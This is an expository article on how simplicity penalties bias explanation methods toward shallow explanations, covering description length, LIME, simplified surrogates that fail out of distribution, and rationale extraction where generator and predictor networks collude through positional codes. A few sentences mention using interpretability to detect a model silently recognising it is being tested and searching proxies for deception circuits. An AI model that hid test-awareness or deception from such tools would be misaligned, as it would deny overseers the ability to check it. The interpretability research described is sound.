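# Simplicity penalties in explanation methods and the bias toward shallow explanations

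## What simplicity penalties are and when they can mislead

A simplicity penalty is a term in a method's objective, or a fixed limit on size, that favors shorter or smaller explanations. Most methods for explaining machine-learning models contain one. They score an explanation by how well it matches what the model does, and lower the score for every extra rule, component, word or feature (a property of the input that the model represents). The penalty keeps explanations short enough for people to read, but it may also bias methods toward explanations that reproduce a model's answers and leave out part of how the model reaches them.

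### What there is to explain

A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations governed by numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them gradually until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are right. An engineer can therefore read every weight, and every intermediate number (or activation) that the network computes, and still not know how it tells a cat from a dog. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who has perfect knowledge of the fundamental particles but would still have to work out what large collections of them do.

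Explaining a network means describing its mechanism, the intermediate steps by which it turns an input into an output, at a level that a person can follow. Printing the whole chain of operations would be accurate, but *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that it would be of no use to a human. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) adds that nobody memorises hundreds of billions of weights. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need both.

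So every usable explanation leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, infer that every explanation will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and they recommend grading faithfulness by degree. If they are right, a method isn't flawed just because its explanations omit things. It matters which things they omit, and the simplicity penalty strongly influences that.

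### Error plus lambda times length

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat an explanation as a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Their general objective has two terms, one for the mismatch between the two models and one for the complexity of the simpler one. In its most common form, a method searches for the explanation that minimises

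error + λ × length

where λ (lambda) sets the price of one unit of length. At λ = 0 length is free and the full copy of the model wins. As λ rises, shorter explanations win even if they make more mistakes.

"Length" can mean, for example, the number of rules, the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights (*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, 2026). Two common measures are L0, the number of non-zero activations, and L1, the sum of their absolute sizes. For the four activations 0, 3, 0 and 0.5, L0 is 2 and L1 is 3.5. L0 is closer to what people mean by "few parts", but it changes only in whole-number steps, which gives a training procedure no slope to follow. Many methods use L1 for that reason, although shrinking the 3 to a 2 lowers L1 without reducing the number of active parts. Researchers also apply both measures to weights.

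All of these are proxies for the mental effort it takes to understand an explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines complexity as that effort, but finds that the formulas in the literature measure various notions of size.

Some methods have no visible λ. They may instead set a budget ("use at most ten features") and minimise error within it, or set a tolerance for error and look for the shortest explanation that meets it. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) take the second approach in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* when they count the fewest features that determine a prediction to within a chosen margin. Both versions still trade accuracy against length, but they fix one of the two in advance.

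### Counting both terms in bits

There is an older and more principled version of the same trade, which comes from information theory. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts from the observation that any regularity in data allows someone to write the data down more briefly. A string of 10,000 binary digits that repeats 0001 over and over fits into a one-line program. A string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The principle tells us to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

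L(H) + L(D|H)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D once the hypothesis is known. This is called a two-part code. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to write down, while a curve that passes through every point leaves no errors but takes many bits to state. The total is smallest somewhere between the two. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes that nobody has to choose a λ, since both terms are in bits. L(H) does, however, depend on the code chosen for writing hypotheses.

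*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-part code to explanations, with the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis. The first part is the length of the explanation in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to correct it wherever it departs from the network's behaviour. The description length is the sum of the two.

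### Matching outputs and matching steps

Everything so far depends on what counts as error, and there are two quite different standards for this. Behavioural match is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs on a given set of inputs. Mechanistic faithfulness is how much the explanation uses the same intermediate steps as the model.

Two sorting programs can produce the same outputs in different ways. Insertion sort goes through a list from left to right and slots each number into its place among those before it. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and then merges the two. Given 4, 3, 2, 1, both return 1, 2, 3, 4, and they agree on every other list too. An explanation of merge sort that describes insertion sort therefore matches the program's behaviour perfectly but is wrong about how it works. Ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component to see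 what changes, can reveal the mistake. If we delete the last step of each program, insertion sort stops at 2, 3, 4, 1 and merge sort stops at 3, 4, 1, 2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise consider an explanation faithful only if its intermediate values, as well as its outputs, closely match the network's own.

This can matter a good deal outside computer science. Rudin's example is predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Models for this typically use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the American data. A simple explanation that mentions only race could match a model's predictions fairly well but be wrong about what the model computes. Rudin thinks this may have happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and concluded that the score depended on race.

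A good fit score does not rule the problem out. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used LIME, which approximates a model near a single input with a simple linear formula, to explain one prediction of a small decision tree whose rules they could read. The tree attributes handwriting samples from a twelfth-century Bible to its copyists. When they overwrote three of the ten input features with a nonsense value, LIME's fit score rose from 0.13 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect. But the explanation got worse. One of the overwritten features was important to the tree's rule, and the explanation now showed some evidence as pointing the wrong way.

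Not everyone accepts that steps matter in their own right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. Insertion sort is a faithful explanation of merge sort by that standard, because it predicts the same outputs. The standard seems reasonable if one only wants prediction, and users often want prediction. It is less useful to someone who plans to repair or modify the program, or who needs to know what happens when part of it fails.

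### How a shallow explanation wins

A shallow explanation matches a model's behaviour but omits intermediate steps, general rules or contributing parts that the model uses. A hypothetical case shows how such an explanation can score better than the true one. Suppose a network that approves or rejects loan applications checks income and debt, plus three further things for self-employed applicants. The true explanation has length 5 and error 0. A shallow explanation that mentions only income and debt has length 2. It disagrees with the network on 6 in every 100 applications, all from self-employed applicants, so its error is 0.06.

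The true account scores 0 + 5λ and the shallow one scores 0.06 + 2λ. The method picks the account with the lower score, so it picks the shallow one when 3λ exceeds 0.06, or when λ exceeds 0.02.

| λ | True account | Shallow account | Shallow account, no self-employed applicants in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

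The penalty favors the shallow account once λ reaches the account's extra error divided by the length it saves. If the self-employed cases were ten times rarer, the extra error would be 0.006 and the penalty would favor the shallow account from λ = 0.002. As λ rises, the penalty therefore removes rare exceptions before common ones, even when the rare ones are important.

The last column is more troubling. If the test contains no self-employed applicants, both accounts have error 0 and the shallow one wins at any positive λ. Lowering the penalty does not help, because only length separates their scores.

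Description length fixes the first problem but not the second. Suppose each condition takes 20 bits to state, so the true account takes 60 more bits than the shallow one. On 100 applications, listing the shallow account's 6 exceptions takes about 30 bits, so the shallow account still has the shorter total description. On 10,000 applications, the true account is shorter because listing the 600 exceptions takes about 3,270 bits. More data therefore protects against shallow explanations only if it includes the exceptions, and ten million applications from salaried employees would not help.

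Inputs are out of distribution when they differ systematically from those used to fit a model or an explanation. Testing on such inputs reveals shallow explanations of this kind. If a shallow explanation agrees with the model on every possible input, as with the sorting programs, new inputs don't help and one has to examine the steps.

### The claim and its opposite

The claim examined here is that simplicity penalties systematically push explanation methods toward shallow explanations, and that the usual tests of behavioural match fail to detect this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises this concern about circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. A minimal circuit may omit variables that matter only on rare inputs, and so miss a pathway that becomes active only under unusual or hostile prompts.

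In very small networks, explanations often tie on fit, leaving only length to decide between them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each could be read as logic gates in an average of about 536 ways. Preferring the simplest did not single out one explanation. Large networks may behave differently, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes more generally that when some explanation fits exactly, asking fewer questions of the network cannot reduce the number of explanations that fit. It also treats a preference for simplicity as a legitimate way to narrow them down.

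The opposite claim is that compression finds real structure because mechanisms are compact. A network that generalises to new inputs must have learned regularities, which make a short description possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count simplicity among the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and think current methods underweight it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) goes further and defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that minimises the description length of its behaviour. By that definition, the shortest complete description cannot be shallow, although a method could still fail to find it.

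Gauderis and colleagues defend a more guarded version, which seeks the shortest explanation only among those that reproduce each component's function to within a set tolerance. This would exclude the wrong sorting program. They also cite evidence that compression often yields parts people can interpret, but their argument for expecting this in general relies on the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that compression alone is not understanding. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand.

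The best experimental support comes from *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well et al., 2025), which studies how to train networks rather than how to explain them. The researchers began with small networks that exactly solve six grammar tasks, such as matching brackets, and let a search procedure modify them under different penalties. With full description length as the penalty, the final networks stayed within 2% of the best possible test score on every task. With an L1 penalty on the weights, they fell short by up to 16%, and with only a size limit, by up to 39%. The researchers argue that L1 penalizes the size of the weights rather than the information in them, since a single small weight with enough decimal places could in principle hold an entire text.

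This is good but imperfect evidence that the shortest hypothesis tends to capture the true rule behind the data. On a toy fragment of English, a search that minimized description length cut the network from 870 bits to 414 with no loss on the training sentences, but the shorter network gave zero probability to a word that the grammar allows.

Simplicity penalties can also mislead an explanation because the network being explained may not have learned the short rule. The exact solution for matching one kind of bracket took 113 bits, but the search under L1 turned it into a 753-bit network that did the task less well. Ordinary training is much closer to using penalties like L1 than to minimizing full description length. A method that looks for the shortest account of such a network's behaviour could easily return the 113-bit rule, which would describe bracket matching well but the network poorly.

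## Simplified copies of a model that fail on new inputs

Researchers often explain a complicated model by building a simpler copy, known as a surrogate or proxy, and studying the copy instead. They usually check the copy's behaviour on inputs similar to those they used to build it, so these checks don't show how it behaves on other inputs.

### LIME and its complexity term

LIME, the method that misread the Bible-copyist tree described earlier, builds a new surrogate for every prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input x as the simple model g that minimises

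L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model. The first term, L, measures how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood of x. If x is a text, LIME creates thousands of variants by deleting words at random, runs f on all of them, and adds up the squared differences between f's outputs and g's. The weighting πₓ makes a variant count for more the closer it is to x, so g has to be most accurate on texts that are nearly the same as the original.

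The second term, Ω, is the simplicity penalty. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for explanations of up to K words and to infinity for anything longer, so the explanation is a list of at most K words with a weight for each.

Suppose a classifier flags a review as a complaint only if it contains both "not" and "good", and that the four possible variants (both words, either one alone, or neither) count equally. With a budget of K = 2, the best fit gives each word a weight of 1/3. With K = 1, one word gets a weight of 1/2 and the other disappears, so a reader might conclude that "good" is a sign of a complaint. The total squared error rises only from 1/3 to 1/2. Even the two-word version leaves out the rule that the words must occur together, because a weighted sum can't express it.

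Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the second problem. They write that if a model is far from linear even close to x, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind, and they suggest reporting how well g fits the variants. They also show that a short list can be very useful. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them in the atheism group. This was enough to see that the classifier would do badly elsewhere, without a complete account of how it worked.

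LIME is designed to be accurate only near one input, so its surrogates may well fail further away. But researchers who simplify a whole network, or part of one, usually hope to learn what algorithm it uses. Knowing the algorithm should also let them predict what the network will do on new inputs.

### Copies that match only on familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this hope in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, made simplified copies, and compared the copies with the originals on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

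The simplifications targeted attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. At each position, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, for each position it can draw on. It takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match the query best. The team simplified this process in three ways:

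- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most. The copy keeps the first few directions and discards the rest.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups, and the copy replaces each one with the average of its group.
- One-hot attention leaves the keys and queries alone but makes the head take information only from the single best match.

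SVD limits the number of directions, and clustering limits the number of groups. The team fitted both to 1,000 training sequences. One-hot attention does not depend on any data.

The first task was to close brackets correctly in strings like ([]{}). The training set had 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The original two-layer networks were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. The first layer seemed to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

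A copy that kept only four of the 32 directions in the second layer made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original still got nearly everything right, but the copy often disagreed with it. Testing only on familiar patterns would have suggested that four directions explain the head. Friedman and colleagues plot the gap and describe it as considerable, but don't give a number. Clustering produced the same kind of gap.

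The errors suggest that the copy kept a coarse feature, whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but represented the exact depth less precisely. On new patterns, it tended to pick a position that was an even number of places away from the right one. On familiar strings, the coarse feature was usually enough. With eight directions, the copy still failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Directions that the network needs only for deep nesting barely vary in shallow strings, so SVD drops them to save space and the usual test doesn't detect the loss. This closely resembles the loan example from the previous section, in which the test included no self-employed applicants.

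One-hot attention caused the opposite problem. The copy matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At these depths, the original often gave the correct bracket the most attention but also gave some to other brackets, which could make its answer wrong. The one-hot copy attended only to the bracket with the most attention, which removed this source of error. The copy therefore fails as an explanation, because someone relying on it would expect the original to handle strings that it actually gets wrong.

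### How far the result extends

The team repeated the SVD test on larger networks, which had four layers of four heads each and predicted the next character in computer code. They trained the networks on about 200,000 Java functions and simplified one head at a time. The simplified copies agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification.

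The gap was small when the network was predicting spaces and Java keywords, and larger for closing brackets and names that had already appeared in the function. The worst case was a head that seemed to help copy earlier names. With 16 of the head's 64 directions left, the simplified copy agreed with the original on 75% of repeated names in Java and on as few as 61% in the other languages, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. The Java result on the familiar test would already have shown that this copy was poor. The bracket networks are more worrying because their copies looked almost perfect on that test.

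Some unfamiliar inputs caused no trouble. The copies showed no discernible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because real code offers many other clues about which bracket comes next. On a task that turns instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the copies did just as well when the test combined a familiar verb, "jump", in new ways, and only slightly worse when it used longer sequences. Earlier work had found that networks that handle "jump" well represent it much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted to those verbs would probably work for "jump" too. A copy seems to fail when new inputs depend on something that was rare or faint in the data used to build it, not merely because the inputs are new.

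It is less clear how much simplicity causes these failures. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the copies to more varied data would close some of the gaps, which would make this partly a sampling problem. But they also point out that a feature can be important for generalisation and still account for little of the variation in a network's activations. SVD would drop such a feature even if the data included it, and the failure would then come from the limit on the copy's size. The experiments do not separate these two causes. The researchers also used small networks and simplified only one part at a time, and they expect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

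### Later tests and a counterexample

Since then, researchers have increasingly treated testing out of distribution as a requirement for explanations. *Position* (2026) argues that an explanation should predict behaviour under changes to the inputs that are chosen to leave the proposed mechanism intact but break any shortcut that could produce the same answers. This is more demanding than collecting unusual inputs. The paper also cites a 2022 finding that common measures of faithfulness can mislead on out-of-distribution inputs, so it recommends comparing every explanation with a random one.

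*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies a similar idea to large language models. An explanation of an odd behaviour implies that certain changes to the prompt would alter it, and a researcher can test this by making those changes. But interpretability tools are most valuable for questions that no change of prompt can settle, such as whether a model has recognised, without saying so, that it is being tested. A good score on the checkable questions is only indirect evidence of performance on these.

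*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) makes the best case for cheap copies. It used smaller language models as stand-ins for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Explanations computed on two Qwen models, with roughly 7 and 14 billion parameters, reached over 90% fidelity to those computed on GPT-4o itself, and the finding generally held on additional datasets. This is useful to anyone who wants to find the redundant or malicious parts of a prompt without paying for a large model. The result shows that the models respond to similar parts of the prompt, but it provides little evidence that they process those parts in the same way.

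Sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which researchers now use as readable stand-ins for parts of large models, raise the same difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls it the "proxy fidelity problem" and gives the example of researchers who search such a proxy for circuits involved in deception and find none. The original model might have no such circuits, or the proxy might have failed to copy them.

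### Whether readers reward simplicity

Research on everyday causal reasoning gives some reason to doubt that people will notice when an explanation is too simple. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. They could choose one disease that caused both symptoms or two diseases that caused one each. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

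That may be reasonable, since having two diseases is usually less likely than having one. So Lombrozo gave other students the frequency of each disease and varied the numbers. Their choices changed with the numbers, but as if they had started out believing the single disease was about four times as likely as the pair. Even when the pair was ten times more likely, 39% chose the single disease. In a further experiment, students saw individual cases instead of totals, and some of those who chose an unlikely single disease then misremembered how common it was. When the pair was twice as likely, they estimated on average that 19% of the population had the single disease, when the true figure was about 7%.

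The preference for the simpler explanation varies, though. When the pair of diseases was one and a half times as likely as the single disease, 61% chose the single disease, but only 17% did once Lombrozo also told them how many aliens had both diseases. People seem to rely on simplicity when they would otherwise have to work out the probabilities themselves. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference was strong for some arrangements of causes and modest or reversed for others.

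Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, offer a reason for the mistake. Across three studies with 982 participants, they found that people tend to ignore the causes that an explanation rules out. In one scenario, each of three faults was present in 80% of a museum's old clocks, so a clock was four times less likely to have only the first fault than to have only the other two. People on average still favoured the single fault. The bias shrank when the scenario made the absent causes matter. A short explanation of a model also rules things out, by implying that whatever it omits is unimportant. If people overlook that implication too, they will be poor at noticing when an explanation is shallow, but these studies did not test explanations of models.

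*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) raises a concern about judging explanation methods by how people respond to them. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the reader. Limiting complexity is one of the most common ways to make this trade. If persuasive explanations score better in user studies, researchers will publish and imitate the methods that produce them, and accuracy may unintentionally decline. The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no experiments.

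Existing experiments give only limited support to the idea that simpler explanations of models are better. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people to study an image classifier's decisions and then predict its decisions on new images. Some saw attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier. The maps helped people predict how the classifier would label huskies and wolves, a task where it relied on the background. People who saw maps from the best method predicted 84% of its decisions by the end, compared with 63% for people who saw no maps. None of the six mapping methods helped with photographs of two similar species of fox.

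Colin and colleagues checked whether the fox maps were too complicated, using image compression as a rough measure, and found them no more complicated than the others. Simpler maps had been more useful for the huskies and wolves, but over all three tasks complexity was only weakly linked to usefulness. The visual similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes predicted usefulness better. A map can show that the classifier used the ears, but not which feature of the ears mattered. One result does fit Herman's worry. On the tasks where maps helped, some of the top scorers on a standard test of faithfulness were among the least useful methods.

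*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) varied the number of features listed in an explanation from 1 to 19. It showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. The number of features had no detectable effect. An earlier study had found that people predicted a model's output better when the model used fewer features, so the benefit of brevity may depend on the task.

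*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found, in simulations and then with real users, that the value of a short explanation also depends on how much mental effort the reader can spend on it. Faithfulness mattered most for predicting the model's decisions and for checking whether it had used a forbidden feature. A bank employee checking whether a loan model used gender needs to see even a small contribution from it, while a rejected applicant may only want the few factors that counted most.

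## Short extracts offered as the reason for a prediction

The simplest way to explain a prediction about a text is to quote a few words from the text. Such an extract is one kind of rationale, which is any part of the input, or any written text such as a model's chain of thought, that a system presents as the reason for its prediction. LIME's word lists describe a trained classifier from the outside. Some researchers instead build the extraction into the classifier, so that it predicts from the extract alone.

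### Select, then predict

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the standard design, which has two neural networks. A generator reads the whole text and picks some of its words. A predictor sees only those words and predicts the label. Nobody tells the generator which words are the right ones. The two networks train together, on texts and labels alone, to minimise the average of

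‖pred(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here x is the text, y is the correct label, and zₜ is 1 if the generator picks the t-th word and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the predictor's error. The second is the simplicity penalty, which adds λ₁ for each picked word. The third adds λ₂ for each switch between picked and unpicked words, so it is smaller for a phrase than for the same number of scattered words. In the middle of a text, the second and third terms add up to 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ for three adjacent words and 3λ₁ + 6λ₂ for three separate words.

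Lei and colleagues tested the design on 994 beer reviews in which annotators had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. When the system predicted the rating for appearance, it picked 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences about appearance. For a method based on attention, the figure was 80.6%. The generator had learned to find the right topic without training on any annotations, but the test doesn't show how the predictor used the words.

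The penalty for breaks in an extract does not suit every kind of text. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) applied the design to cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the system selects whole paragraphs of facts. Each paragraph makes sense by itself, and they found no benefit in favouring neighbouring paragraphs.

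### Ten clues and a one-word reason

Suppose a classifier of film reviews adds up a score s word by word, then converts it into a probability that the review is positive, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). One review contains ten mildly favourable words, and each adds 0.5 to the score. The total is 5, so the probability is 0.99. Any one of the ten words alone would give 0.62, which is still above one half and so enough for the label "positive".

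Suppose ten words in a text contribute equally to a classifier's label, and any one of them is enough to produce it. A method that looks for the shortest extract that preserves the label will return a single word, say "pleasant", though any of the other nine would do equally well. "Pleasant" supplied only a tenth of the evidence, and the classifier would have given the same label without it, but a reader will probably conclude that the decision depended on it.

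Two measures help to show what has gone wrong. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with rationales marked by people, define them as

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(extract alone)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the extract)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted from the full text. A good extract has a sufficiency score near zero, because the extract alone supports the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the prediction weakens without it. For the film review, the scores are:

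| Words in extract | p(extract alone) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | p(text without extract) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The five-word extract looks almost sufficient, but it leaves out half of the evidence. The other five words support the prediction just as well, which shows up as a low comprehensiveness score for the extract.

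A length penalty will often cut those words. Going from five words to ten raises the probability by only 0.07, so even a small penalty per word outweighs the gain. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, regard such cuts as desirable, because maximising sufficiency alone produces ever more complex explanations for tiny improvements. They cap the number of features and look for the most sufficient set within that limit. This is reasonable if the reader wants to know what would be enough for the prediction, but it does not show everything that contributed. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, found that optimising for sufficiency and small size detects only the smallest set of strongly indicative words. To recover the other relevant words, they added a term that lowers the model's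 score on whatever the extract leaves out.

Real texts can be just as redundant. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) showed people extracts about 30% as long as the film reviews they came from and asked whether each review was positive. Readers judged about 92% of the reviews correctly from passages chosen by the researchers' method, and about 84% from passages chosen at random. An extract can therefore predict the label well and still have little to do with how a particular model reached it. Components inside a network can be similarly redundant.

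### When the choice of words encodes the answer

The ten-word classifier existed before anyone tried to explain it, but in the select-then-predict design the two networks, a generator and a predictor, train together, which allows a different kind of failure. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which the generator infers the label from the text, then selects the first word if the label is negative and the last word if it is positive. The predictor can then get the label from the word's position alone. Every prediction is right and every extract is one word long, but the words are irrelevant. Researchers call this failure collusion or degeneration.

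Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that the size penalty makes such a code the best solution when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and the penalty rises with every added feature. The optimal generator then picks at most one feature. Recognising a handwritten digit from its shape takes many pixels, and each one adds to the penalty. A code is just as accurate with a single pixel, whose position stands for the digit. They also showed this happening with L2X, an existing method with a fixed limit on how many features it can pick. When L2X could pick only one pixel per image, it classified digits with 96% accuracy.

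They also proved that the penalty can remove a feature that affects every prediction. Suppose the risk of death for patients with chest pain depends on a heart scan if their troponin (a blood marker of heart injury) is abnormal, and on a chest X-ray if it is normal. The generator can select the scan or the X-ray based on the troponin value, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which of the two it receives. Including troponin would increase the penalty without improving accuracy, so the best-scoring extract omits it. This explanation is shallow because it leaves out the step that determines which evidence matters.

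Collusion also occurs in ordinary training. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, a 2025 study of text classifiers, reports it in most cases. The generator would eventually pick the first sentence for one class and a later sentence for the other. The researchers avoided the problem by keeping only versions of the model that picked from similar positions for both classes.

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that these codes can arise even if the data contain no misleading patterns. They had a generator pick a random 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these extracts reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58% right from the same extracts, so they contained little real evidence. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews,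 and a generator that picks at random cannot encode the label in its choices, so the experiment mainly shows that a predictor can easily memorise meaningless extracts.

In their second, more relevant test, they trained an attacker network to pick words from a review that would make the predictor give the wrong label. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard design, though some of those successes may have come from real evidence, since beer reviews often mix praise with complaints. Liu and colleagues then trained the predictor to favor neither label when given the attacker's picks, and the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

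This remedy also improved the extracts. On hotel reviews rated for service, their overlap with the words people had marked rose from 33.5 to 47.1 out of 100, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Predictive accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%, so choosing by accuracy alone would have favored the worse extracts.

### Checking the words left out

Sufficiency cannot detect collusion because the predictor can get the label from the extract, but comprehensiveness can detect it because a coded extract leaves the real evidence in the rest of the text. DeYoung and colleagues reported neither score for select-then-predict models because they considered these models faithful by construction.

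Yu and colleagues built a comprehensiveness check into training. They added a third network, the complement predictor, which predicts the label from the words the generator left out. Training penalizes the generator unless the complement predictor's error exceeds the main predictor's error by a set margin. This penalizes a code that leaves all the evidence outside the extract.

They tried this on a generator that was especially prone to collusion because it received the label predicted from the full text as an extra input. When it selected 10% of the words in beer reviews, only 68.4% of those words matched the human annotations. Adding the complement predictor raised this to 85.7%, while prediction accuracy fell slightly, from 87.1% to 86.2%.

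A harder test used only the sentences about a beer's appearance and limited extracts to about eight words. Without the remedy, a classifier could predict the label from the unselected words with 85.8% accuracy, almost as well as from the extract itself (87.0%). With the remedy, accuracy from the unselected words fell to 73.6%. This was a large improvement, but accuracy was still well above the 51.3% achieved with no words, so the extracts still left out a good deal of evidence. An eight-word limit may be too tight for some reviews, in which case no generator could stay within it and also keep the complement predictor from finding evidence in the unselected words.

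Newer language models haven't eliminated degeneration. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) still treats it as a problem to solve when the generator and predictor are pretrained language models. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, their remedy combined with a stronger earlier design scored 57.7 for overlap on beer appearance with small recurrent networks, but 33.6 with BERT, a pretrained model. More capable networks may find codes more easily, although these two scores alone can't establish that.

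### Extracts that settle on a shortcut

Even without a code, an extract can be a shortcut, a pattern that goes with the label in the training data but that people would not accept as a reason for it. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a negative film review from which the generator picked the phrase "received a lukewarm response". The phrase predicts the label well, but it conveys other people's opinions of the film and doesn't identify what is wrong with it.

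Such an extract may accurately show what the predictor used. That helps a developer looking for flaws in a model, as when LIME revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". But the extract misleads someone who takes it to show what makes the review negative. A length penalty can make this more likely, because it favors a short phrase over a paragraph of criticism that predicts the label only slightly better.

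Sufficiency does not detect shortcuts, because shortcuts also predict the label. Comprehensiveness detects a shortcut if the real evidence is still outside the extract, but the generator can improve its score by adding that evidence and keeping the shortcut. Yu and colleagues saw something like this in a task about how two words in a sentence are related. Given a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans, their system picked "software company" but also "working" and "loans". The researchers suspected that the extra words happened to correlate with the label in the dataset.

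Yue and colleagues use human annotations to find shortcuts. They first train an ordinary generator and predictor without annotations, then run the generator on a smaller set of texts in which people have marked the rationales. If the generator selects three or more consecutive words that people did not mark, the method treats them as a potential shortcut. The final model is trained to give every label equal probability when it is given only those words. On five ERASER datasets, the method made better predictions and agreed more with human rationales than methods with few or no annotations, and it performed comparably to methods trained on full annotations.

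The method assumes that anything the model uses and people don't mark is a shortcut. This is doubtful, because a lukewarm reception is some evidence that a film is poor, even if people don't mark it. The method may also teach a model to produce extracts that people like, which is a different aim from reporting its own reasons.

### Better ways to limit length

Since a charge on every word pushes towards ever shorter extracts, researchers have tried penalties that aim for a chosen length instead. Jain and colleagues changed the word-count term to

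λ₁ max(0, |z|/L − d)

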